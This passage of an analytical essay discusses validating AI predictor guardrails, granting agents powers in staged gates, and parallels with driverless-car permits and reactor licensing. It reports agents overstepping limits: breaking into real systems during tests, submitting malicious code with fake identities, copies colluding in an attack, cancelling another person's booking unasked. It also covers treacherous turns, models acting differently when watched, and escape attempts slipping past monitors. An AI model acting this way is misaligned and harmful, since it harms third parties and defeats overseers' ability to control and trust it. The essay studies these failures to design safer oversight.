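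Metaculus avoids the problem by having professionals and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' lead over a team of the ten best bots fell from about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer. The summer lead is far from statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

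Some of this skill may be copied from other people. On its market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, which combines many people's opinions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the results of 527 forecasters and found that none clearly beat that price, while 442 did worse. A system could therefore do well on these questions by copying the price, but it would have nothing to copy when it assessed a new agent that few people had studied.

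These systems are mostly ordinary language models inside programs that search for news and combine several forecasts, and none of them is a Scientist AI. Their results are good evidence that machines can reach expert accuracy on public questions, but much weaker evidence of honesty. A system with a hidden goal could forecast elections and share prices accurately and skew its answers only on the few questions that affected the goal.

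### From checkable questions to new agents

A predictor that scores well on ordinary questions may do worse on verdicts about agents. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), lists conditional questions, causal questions and questions about AI progress among the open problems in AI forecasting. A verdict on a new agent involves all three, since it is an estimate of how much more likely some harm becomes if people run a particular AI system.

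About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the best human forecasters were still better than AI at conditional questions. Causal questions are even harder, because past records often fit several explanations, as the payment company's outages did.

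The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to measure what the change caused. The same approach would suit a guardrail, which compares what happens if an agent acts with what happens if it doesn't. A company could copy its test servers, let the agent make its change on half of the copies, and score the predictor on how well it forecast the difference. This would work for predictions about outages, but not for those about the world economy, which can't be copied or rerun.

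Forecasts about AI have often underestimated its progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. This case proves little by itself, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but Alexander writes that the best forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A predictor with the same bias would underestimate what a new agent could do, and therefore probably how much harm it could cause.

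A record on short-term questions may also fail to settle disputes about long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with experts on risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Their records so far therefore give no reason to prefer either group's forecasts where they disagree about the rest of the century.

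A predictor's record is hardest to extend to agents stronger than any it covers. Developers could at least measure how quickly accuracy declines by training a predictor on data about agents up to a certain level of ability, then scoring it on agents one, two and three generations later. If its miss rate rose from 1% to 3% to 10%, they would have good reason not to rely on it for the fourth generation. If the miss rate stayed at 1%, they could be more hopeful, although a new ability in the fourth generation might still raise it.

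A predictor could also be more cautious when it lacks data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes searching for pessimistic but still plausible theories and using them to cap the estimated risk from above. Suppose a theory with a 90% probability implies a 0.1% chance of harm, and a rival theory with a 10% probability implies a 30% chance. The average is about 3%, but a cautious guardrail would use a figure closer to 30%. The method protects people only if the true theory is among those the predictor considers. The paper ends with open problems that researchers must solve before the method can become a practical guardrail.

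Developers can also score the predictor's estimates of its own reliability, as Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. If the predictor gives a range for each answer that should contain the right value 90% of the time, testers can check whether it does, first on familiar questions and then on unfamiliar ones. A predictor whose ranges widen as questions become less familiar would be much more useful for a handoff than one that is slightly more accurate but equally confident about everything.

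### Searching for dangerous predictors

LawZero's own test examines the training method instead of individual verdicts. The safety theorem assumes that dangerous predictors are very rare among those that fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues outline in their 2026 paper how researchers could try to refute that assumption.

The researchers would generate many networks with random weights and measure how accurately each predicts, to find out how common each level of accuracy is. They would also train predictors many times from different starting points and record the accuracy each one reaches. Then they would search for dangerous predictors at those levels of accuracy, using red-teamers or a program that looks for bad cases. If they found many at one level, the claim that dangerous predictors are rare there would be false.

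If 300 training runs produced no dangerous predictor, the 3/n rule would show only that fewer than about 1% of runs produce one. To support a claim of one in a million, researchers would need three million runs. That many runs would be feasible only with tiny models, which may be harmless simply because they are weak. According to Bengio and colleagues, certifying the claim would take a structural argument or a reliable way to sample predictors at each level of accuracy.

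Another proposed check tests whether training favours dangerous predictors by accident. Researchers would compare predictors of similar accuracy to see whether they could identify the dangerous ones from measurements available during training, such as the size of the weight updates. If they could, training might be drifting towards dangerous predictors. This test seems more practical because it needs fewer examples, but researchers would still have to construct some dangerous predictors.

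A predictor may also contain knowledge that never shows up in its answers. The Explainer's statements should expose some hidden reasoning, but Bengio and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem, because a network could represent something it can't put into words.

### Milestones before a handoff

LawZero has set no standard for a handoff, but each of the following milestones would provide some of the evidence:

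- The predictor matches the best human forecasters on several thousand questions about future events, without seeing market prices. This would show general skill at forecasting, but little about agents.
- It rates 30,000 varied software changes as safe, and none causes serious harm. This would put the failure rate for similar changes below about 1 in 10,000, which might be enough to let an agent install them unattended.
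- It correctly forecasts the effect of an agent's actions in test systems that researchers can reset and rerun. This would show that it can tell causes from coincidences, at least in software.
- It catches all of about 1,700 planted flaws, made by teams whose methods are not in its data. This would put its miss rate for such flaws below 0.18%.
- It forecasts sealed experiments on each new generation of agents as accurately as on the one before. This would be the best available evidence that its skill carries over to stronger agents.
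- Independent teams search hundreds of trained predictors and find no dangerous ones. This would rule out a common failure of the training method, but not a rare one.

Even if a predictor met every item on this list, one could still hold that no record can justify building a superintelligent agent. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software. They wrote that experiments could show a reliability model to be wrong but could never confirm it at the levels required, so engineers had to accept a lower standard or give up on measuring reliability. The problem is worse for superintelligent agents, because the record would contain only agents that people had survived, and the first failure of a much stronger one might leave nobody able to correct the predictor.

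The usual reply is that this standard would also rule out aircraft, which carry software whose reliability nobody could measure in advance. But people accepted that software when each crash did limited damage and investigators could learn from it. The comparison therefore holds for handoffs where the worst outcome is an outage or a large financial loss, and a good record could be enough to justify those. For a superintelligent agent, a bad record would be a decisive reason to stop, but even with a good record, the decision would depend mainly on whether people believed the argument for the predictor's design.

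## Widening an agent's powers step by step

If a good record can justify only handoffs where the worst outcome is limited, developers could start a new agent with very little power and add more as its record grows. A gate is a point where the agent's powers may grow only if someone has supplied specified evidence. Suppose the payment company has designed a repair agent with its predictor's help, and the predictor checks every change the agent proposes. The company still has to decide what the agent may do on its first day and what evidence to require before letting it do more.

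### Five kinds of power

A company can widen at least five of an agent's powers separately. It can let the agent work longer before a person looks at the results, give it tools and permissions to read and change more systems, let it spend more money, and run more copies of it at once. It can also give the agent more freedom to take irreversible actions, such as deleting a customer's records.

An agent can have a lot of one power and little of another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes one agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision, and another that has many tools but often stops to ask its user for advice. The paper defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, which shrinks from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer, who has only an emergency off-switch. These levels measure only supervision,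 so the payment company would need separate limits on money and copies. Feng and colleagues also point out that approval may add little safety. An agent that can earn money by itself once a user clicks "yes" is about as risky as one that needs no click.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, distinguish what an agent can do from what it may do. Under their scheme, written for ExxonMobil, an agent's capability sets the upper limit on its permission level. Reviewers then lower that level, if necessary, until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the application. The assessment depends heavily on whether people can undo the agent's actions. An engineer can reverse a change to stored code, but not a command that an agent has already run at a chemical plant. ExxonMobil's reviewers judge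 the risk with questionnaires, and a trustworthy predictor could also give them a probability.

An agent's permissions can also differ by skill. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a sales agent may assess potential customers freely but only draft contract negotiations, and large refunds stay under human control however good its record is. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests separate limits on which permissions an agent may pass on to other agents. The payment company would need such a limit if its agent could start copies of itself, because an agent that is good at repairs may be poor at judging which agents to trust.

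All of these schemes require more than ability. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the point most relevant to a handoff, that skill at analysis is not evidence that a system can safely act alone. Even if the predictor forecasts outages very well, the company needs a separate record for the agent.

### Four gates for one agent

*Soei* (2026) proposes what evidence to require for each of five levels of coding agent, from one that only suggests code to one that installs it unattended. The table below applies the same idea to the repair agent, which starts by drafting changes for engineers to install. The figures are illustrative, and a real company would have to choose its own.

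| Gate | New power | Evidence required | Trigger for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Install a change once an engineer approves it | 300 varied drafts in a row without a serious fault; reviewers catch at least 45 of 50 planted faults | Reviewers catch fewer than 45 of the next 50 planted faults |
| 2 | Install reversible changes alone, as one copy, for up to an hour | 3,000 approved changes in a row without an outage; 300 successful practice reversals | Three outages within 1,000 changes, or one failed reversal |
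| 3 | Work for a day at a time, in ten copies, and spend up to $1,000 a day | 300 day-long trials of ten copies together on test servers, without a serious breach | Unapproved contact between copies, an attempt to exceed a limit, or an exhausted risk budget |
| 4 | Delete expired customer records without approval | 30,000 proposed deletions that people checked and found correct | One wrong deletion |

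The planted faults at the first gate test the reviewers. Weber and Taneja (2026) point out in *The Digital Apprentice* that a low correction rate may mean that the agent is good or that its reviewers have stopped paying attention. Suppose the reviewers correct 9 drafts in 1,000. If they catch 90% of planted faults, the drafts probably contained about 10 real ones. If they catch 30%, there were probably about 30, and the company has installed about 21 of them.

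By the 3/n rule, 3,000 changes without an outage put the outage rate below about 0.1%. At 20 changes a day, that takes five months. The trigger at the second gate, three or more outages in 1,000 changes, allows for some bad luck. If the true outage rate is 0.1%, about 8% of batches of 1,000 changes will set it off. If the rate has risen to 0.5%, about 88% will.

The third gate needs trials of ten copies together because one copy's record can't show what several will do. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in were supposed to work independently. According to *AI Safety*, about 1,200 of them swapped over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group. It would also help to add the longer tasks, the copies and the money one at a time, so that the company can tell which caused any trouble.

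People can't practise reversing an irreversible action, so before the fourth gate the agent only proposes deletions and people carry them out. At 100 proposals a day, checking 30,000 takes 300 days. If none are wrong, that suggests an error rate below about 1 in 10,000. Even that rate could mean one wrong deletion every 100 days, so the agent should be allowed to delete only records the company could do without.

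Companies may not know in advance which actions are irreversible. *AI Safety* describes an Australian who asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. Without being asked, the agent cancelled the booking of the person at the front of the queue. The user told it to restore the booking at once, but it couldn't.

Weber and Taneja make promotion harder than demotion. Promotion requires evidence and a recorded human decision, while demotion is automatic when quality falls. Their rule also requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three review periods earlier. Taken literally, this would hold back an agent that had never needed correcting, since its rate can't fall below zero. A ceiling on the rate seems enough. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* suggests a waiting period after a demotion, so that an agent near the threshold isn't repeatedly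 promoted and demoted.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify an agent's level of autonomy, much as regulators issue permits for driverless cars. A change to the agent's tools or surroundings would invalidate the certificate, although renewal after a minor change could be quick. Widening an agent's powers is such a change, so the evidence used to approve each step comes from conditions that will no longer hold once the step is taken.

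At every gate, the company could also ask the predictor how likely the agent is to cause harm with its new powers, and score the answer later. This would add a few verdicts about agents to the validation record, which is otherwise mostly about software.

### A budget for small risks

Small risks can add up over ten software changes, and an unattended agent may take a thousand actions. Suppose the chance of some serious harm is one in a million if the agent does nothing, which corresponds to log-odds of −13.82. Each approved action raises the log-odds by 0.01, and the increases add. After n actions, the log-odds are

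−13.82 + 0.01n.

| Approved actions | Total rise in log-odds | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 in a million |
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 in a million |
| 500 | 5 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 1,382 | 13.82 | 50% |

A guardrail with a threshold α of 1, or even 0.02, would allow every one of these actions. With a threshold of 1, an agent whose actions each raised the log-odds by 0.99 would need only 14 of them to bring the probability above 50%. Limiting the increase from each action therefore doesn't limit the total increase unless somebody also limits the number of actions.

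The safety theorem sets a separate limit, A_safe, for the whole period of use. Bengio and colleagues write that developers must first establish how the risks of single releases combine. If developers also limit the number of releases, they can then divide A_safe among the releases. For example, if A_safe is 0.7 and the risks of 1,000 actions simply add, each action may raise the log-odds of harm by up to 0.0007, and the final chance of harm is about two in a million.

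Equal shares of the budget would block many useful actions, because most actions use almost none of their share and a few need much more. With a running total, 950 routine actions might use 0.0001 each, leaving an average of about 0.012 for the other 50. The threshold could also tighten as the agent uses up its budget, or the total could return to zero at the start of each task. Bengio and colleagues mention running totals, changing thresholds and resets, but leave them to future work.

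Resets are the riskiest of these options. If the agent spreads its 1,000 actions over 20 tasks, each task uses 0.5 of its 0.7 budget and looks acceptable. But unless the risk from each task disappears when the task ends, the total is still 10 and the chance of harm is still 2.2%. Separate budgets for copies have the same fault. If ten copies each use up a budget of 0.7, together they raise the log-odds of harm by 7, which brings the chance of harm to about 1 in 900.

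Adding up the risks of separate actions may also underestimate their combined risk. Removing a backup might add 0.01 while the main database works, and switching off an alarm might add 0.01 while the backup exists, but doing both might add 3. A guardrail can account for the missing backup when evaluating the alarm request if its input includes the record of earlier queries. The 2026 design makes that record optional, but it should probably be required for an agent.

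A more basic problem is that, to keep this budget, the predictor has to distinguish a chance of 1 in a million from 1.01 in a million. People would need tens of billions of trials to check that by counting how often harm occurred. If the predictor reported no increase for any of the 1,000 actions, the running total would stay at zero while the real chance of harm rose to 2.2%. The company could guard against this by adding at least 0.001 to the total for every action. An agent with a budget of 0.7 would then have to stop for human review after at most 700 actions, however safe they looked.

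### Does good conduct predict more good conduct?

Gates are useful only if an agent that behaves well at one level will probably behave well at the next. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how this could fail, in what he called a treacherous turn. An AI with goals people would reject does best by cooperating while they can still switch it off, and may turn on them without warning once they can't.

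He also thought the record would probably look encouraging until then. Weak systems cause accidents because they are incompetent, so making them smarter makes them safer at first. Engineers would see accidents fall year after year and conclude that the trend would continue. The AI also does not have to deceive anyone from the start. An AI built to please its owner might do so in ordinary ways until it could tamper with the owner's brain.

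A simple calculation shows how gates would affect three kinds of agent. Suppose a careless agent has a 50% chance of failing each gate, a sound agent sometimes fails through bad luck, and a treacherous agent always passes.

| Kind of agent | Share at the start | Chance of passing each gate | Share after four gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 95% | 86% |
| Careless | 10% | 50% | 0.8% |
| Treacherous | 10% | 100% | 13% |

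The gates remove nearly all the careless agents, but the share of treacherous agents among those that remain rises from 10% to 13%. The calculation assumes that treacherous agents never make mistakes. A real one might misjudge how strong it is and act too early, when people could still stop it. Low-stakes gates would then be a good place to catch it.

### What agents did in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found that some of the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to conceal their actions, so these were not treacherous turns.

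The incidents still show a problem with gates that count failures. In July, Anthropic had found three such incidents among 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, an agent would have about a 53% chance of completing 30,000 runs without an incident. But when Anthropic recreated one kind of situation, a badly configured test with no permitted solution, its Mythos 5 model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. A low average rate can hide a high rate in a rare situation, and new powers put an agent in situations it has rarely or never met.

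Anthropic had some warning, because it had already seen milder biased reasoning and recklessness in its models, but its pre-release checks didn't reveal how severe these faults could become. This suggests that companies should reduce an agent's powers after minor recklessness, even when it does no damage. Two newer models took such actions about 30% of the time in similar tests, which is a large improvement but still far too often for an unattended agent.

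The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had its own incident in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. Its technical paper, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, counts 19 cases of unsanctioned action, some aimed at real people, in 122 attempts. As far as AISI knows, nobody was harmed. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error left the tasks with no apparent solution, and that the testers hadn't realised they needed to tell models with alignment training not to manipulate people.

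*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, an earlier study by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed case of any of the four models it tested sabotaging safety research. The July incident doesn't contradict this result, because the models and tasks differed. It shows that a clean result on one kind of task may reveal little about behavior on another.

In October, AISI returned to the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack an outside software project. According to *AI Safety*, the agent submitted malicious code, created fake identities to support it, and kept pressing the project's maintainer to accept the code after it had been identified as harmful. It is unclear from the technical paper Willison quotes how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

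Asking a model may not settle such doubts. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when Anthropic questioned it about its own incident, sometimes acknowledging that its actions might have real consequences. A company can't replace testing how an agent behaves with asking the agent about its behavior.

A model may also assume permission that nobody gave. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed the case with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Similarly, the repair agent might take an instruction such as "clear whatever is slowing the service" as permission to disable its monitoring software if that software was slowing the service. The agent should have no permission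 to change its own monitoring at any gate.

### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. An agent that behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched could pass the tests at every step and still be dangerous.

Models may also behave worse in tests than they would in the real world. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might have refused in the real world. Mythos 5, however, kept attacking in replays with clearer evidence that the surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

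Triggers for reducing an agent's powers depend on monitors noticing misconduct, which is becoming harder. In May 2026, AISI judged that existing oversight largely worked, but listed more than twenty ways it could degrade. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI also writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that alignment "is not solved".

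凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the December tests, reports that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether someone was monitoring them. In the weakest simulated test environment, 45% of one recent model's escape attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The recent model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. It was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the cases requiring the most complex actions.

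Companies can make tests harder to recognise. *AI Safety* proposes a monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions through a one-way channel and never interacts with the agent. The payment company could use one during the agent's ordinary work, so there would be no separate test to recognise. The monitor should probably give more weight to the agent's actions than to its explanations. Anthropic tried new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on its past incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to conclude that the model's surroundings were simulated.

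### Would an agent built on a predictor behave differently?

Bengio traces this kind of misconduct to imitation of human text and to training that rewards results. Scientist AI is meant to avoid both, and nobody has built it at full scale, so the 2026 incidents don't show whether an agent built on such a predictor would lie or break into other systems. An early version fine-tuned from an existing model would still have been trained to imitate human text, so the incidents are fairly direct evidence about it.

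Some of the failures don't depend on how the model was trained. Several of the agents had unclear limits, more access than their developers intended, or tasks with no permitted solution. A company could make the same mistakes with an agent whose predictor was perfectly honest.

An honest predictor's estimate could let a harmful action through if the evidence suggests that the action will run in a simulation. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of causing serious harm on a real network and none on a simulated one. If the evidence gives a 95% chance that the network is simulated, the honest estimate of harm is 3%. A lenient guardrail might allow the action, which could then damage a real system. The code around the predictor could instead query it for the chance of harm assuming that the network is real. The guardrail would then block some harmless actions in tests, but that seems a minor drawback.

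Similarly, the code could estimate how likely the company's managers would be to approve an action if they understood it, and require human approval in doubtful cases. This would help with routine instructions that seem to permit too much, but not if the managers themselves wanted something harmful.

Bostrom's argument applies more weakly to an agent built on a predictor if the training makes coordinated deception very rare. In the example above, reducing the treacherous share from 10% to one in a million before the first gate would leave it at about one in a million after the fourth. The gates would then mainly have to catch honest mistakes, which they can do fairly well while the damage is limited. If the training doesn't have that effect, passing all four gates wouldn't reveal the failure. So the company would need other evidence about the training before it gave the agent any power that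 could do irreparable harm.

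## Driverless vehicle permits and reactor licences

Regulators already grant permissions for some dangerous machines in stages, as California does for driverless cars and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does for power reactors. A regulator of AI agents could copy rules from both systems, but those rules depend on facts about cars and reactors that aren't true of agents.

### Three stages on the road

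In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. The DMV's present rules date from 28 April 2026, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises them. For an ordinary car meant to run without a driver, the stages are:

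| Stage | Evidence required first | Driver's seat | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Trials in controlled conditions; a safety case | A trained test driver who can take over at once | Free rides only |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver; reports of system failures, collisions and hard braking; an updated safety case | Empty | Free rides only |
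| Deployment | 50,000 miles without a driver; the same kinds of report; an updated safety case | Empty | Fares, if the CPUC also agrees |

Heavy trucks need ten times the mileage at each stage.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the driving system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The safety case covers 14 subjects, including cybersecurity, the training of remote staff, and how the company tests for dangerous situations it doesn't yet know about. Federal officials have asked companies for voluntary safety reports for nearly a decade and have mostly received high-level descriptions, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). California makes the safety case compulsory, and the DMV judges its contents, with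 help from outside experts if necessary.

Each permit applies only to a stated set of conditions, called the operational design domain, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and hours. The test miles must cover the whole domain. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the company to certify before deployment that the car can't drive itself outside that domain. Seven kinds of change, from a new level of automation to new days of operation, require a fresh application with 25,000 more test miles and a revised safety case.

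This is probably the easiest part of the system to apply to AI agents, and it is similar to the certificates of autonomy that Feng and colleagues propose. The payment company's repair agent could have a permit to make certain kinds of change to certain servers during certain hours.

The CPUC has its own permit stages. In its pilot programmes, a company may carry passengers but can't charge them. CPUC (2020) added two deployment programmes that allow fares and shared rides, one for cars with a safety driver and one for cars without. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received the first permit in the driverless deployment programme in June 2022. The CPUC requires companies in the driverless programme to report on how their passenger safety plans work in practice, for example when people get in and out.

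A similar ban on charging for agents still in testing would conflict with iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of learning from how people use each release. The ban would keep a company from depending on income from an agent it might have to withdraw. But it would also give the company a strong reason to rush the tests, and a small developer might run out of money before finishing them.

### What test miles can show

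Even 50,000 miles of perfect driving would provide almost no evidence about the rate of deaths. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. The calculation amounts to the 3/n rule.

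A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Injury crashes are more common, but California's 50,000-mile minimum is also too short to measure them reliably. Human drivers in the cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A driverless car with four times that rate would average 0.75 injury crashes in 50,000 miles and have about a 47% chance of finishing the stage without one. The mileage rule can identify very bad drivers, but evidence that a car is safer than that has to come from the safety case.

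Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told Congress that nobody had a proven, practical way to establish the safety of driverless cars before widespread use. She compared the cars to teenagers, who can become good drivers only by driving and who face legal restrictions while they learn. She suggested accepting a lower standard of safety for small trials in controlled places and requiring a higher one for general use. Federal law let a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 cars a year under a safety exemption, and Congress was considering raising the limit to as many as 100,000. Kalra proposed starting with a smaller number and raising it once the cars had proved safe on the road.

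She also thought it sensible to allow driverless cars once people judged them safer than the average human driver, since waiting for near-perfect cars would leave more dangerous human drivers on the road. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the opposite danger, that a crash by an immature car could anger the public enough to stop the industry.

### Waymo's record

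Waymo has now driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares them with all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, using police crash records and excluding freeways. It adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its published rates and reductions imply roughly these counts:

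| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

Injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93%, and those involving cyclists by 86%. The differences are too large to be due to chance. Waymo publishes the analysis itself, which is a reason for caution, but other researchers can reproduce it from crash reports that federal regulators require. The police records miss some crashes involving human drivers, and Waymo corrects for this only in the figures for all injuries. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments therefore probably understate its advantage.

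The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the data don't show that Waymo is safer than a careful person in a new car. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance, so even zero deaths would be only just enough to show a difference.

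The figures also combine many versions of the software, because separating the versions would leave too few crashes to compare. They are therefore evidence about how Waymo develops its cars and decides when they are ready, and only indirectly about the version on the road today. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and later uses the crash record to check that its process for making such decisions works. This check is possible because a bad decision leads to crashes that people notice within weeks, whereas a bad decision to approve an agent might stay hidden for years.

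Waymo also expands in stages beyond those California sets. In Houston, it opened its service to invited riders in February 2026, carried more than 100,000 of them, and opened to everyone in August. In July, it announced that it would begin driving without a specialist behind the wheel in four more cities, at first only for employees.

All of this happened after regulators had let the cars onto the road. Nobody could have collected 271 million driverless miles before getting the first permit.

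### The Cruise suspension

On 10 August 2023, the CPUC approved permits for Cruise and Waymo to charge fares in San Francisco, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

On the evening of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, but struck her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car was designed to clear the road after a side collision, so it pulled towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the other driver fled.

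Cruise met DMV officials the next day. By then, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to a law firm it later hired to investigate. Its staff played a video at the meeting but didn't mention the dragging aloud. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. The DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop, and the law firm thought a poor internet connection might have interrupted the rest. The DMV learned from another government agency that the car had moved again, and received the full video on 13 October.

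On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers without a driver. Cruise could still test with safety drivers in California. Within days it stopped driverless service across the country, and it then recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November. Cruise later paid fines to the CPUC and to federal authorities, and admitted giving federal regulators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

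Pulling over was a safety feature and the right response to most minor collisions, but it was terrible when a person was under the car. An agent's cautious default could go wrong in the same way, for example by undoing a change that had just closed a security hole.

The case also shows how much a regulator can depend on the company it regulates for evidence. Witnesses and police knew about the crash at once, but Cruise had the recording that showed what happened. California now requires deployed cars to have a recorder that saves sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. That minimum wouldn't cover what happened to the pedestrian after the impact, although companies must also explain in their safety cases how they collect and manage crash data. For an AI agent, it would be safer to send a copy of every action to an outside body as it happens, so that nobody at the company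 decides what to show.

### How a reactor reaches full power

The NRC has two main routes to a reactor licence. Under the older one, Part 50 of the federal nuclear rules, a company first submits a preliminary design and safety analysis to apply for a construction permit. It applies for an operating licence later, when it can describe the finished plant.

When a reactor needs one permit for construction and a separate licence for operation, construction can begin before every detail is final, but the company may build a plant it can't use. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and ran low-power tests. It closed in 1989 without entering commercial operation, largely because state and county officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan.

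In the same year, the NRC introduced the combined licence, under Part 52, which authorises both construction and operation before the main building work starts. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the company must carry out, with acceptance criteria for each. A pump might have to deliver a certain flow of water at a certain pressure, for example. The company can't load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant has met every criterion. Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia, received its combined licence in 2012 and had to satisfy nearly 400 of these items. The NRC found in August 2022 that it had met all the criteria.

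After loading the fuel, operators check the control rods and cooling systems, begin a chain reaction, and test the reactor at no more than about 5% of full power. They then raise the power in steps, stopping at each to compare measurements with predictions. At Vogtle 3, this took about nine months, from fuel loading in October 2022 to commercial operation at the end of July 2023. Before the first chain reaction, workers found that a pipe in the cooling system was vibrating, and the repair delayed startup.

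Low-power tests are useful because they limit the damage an accident could do. A reactor that has run briefly at 5% power contains far less radioactive waste than one that has run at full power for a year, and it gives off much less heat after it shuts down. Engineers can also measure how the chain reaction responds to temperature at low power and use the result to predict what will happen at higher power.

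A developer has no equivalent theory for agents. If the repair agent behaves well with access to 5% of the company's servers, it may do so because it can't reach the rest. Restricting its access still limits the damage it can do, but the developer can't be as confident from the results about how it will behave with more access.

The payment company could more easily copy the practice of fixing acceptance criteria in advance. It could publish a list of the evidence required at each gate before anyone trains the agent, so that neither its managers nor the regulator could change the standard after seeing the results. The list would be less complete than a reactor's, though. Engineers design a pump to do a particular job and can test whether it does, but training may give an agent abilities or goals that nobody planned and the list doesn't cover.

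### Estimating accidents too rare to count

The NRC's benchmark is one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the US fleet of about 95 reactors would have roughly one such accident a century. By the 3/n rule, confirming that a new type of reactor meets the benchmark would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total, and several have melted down.

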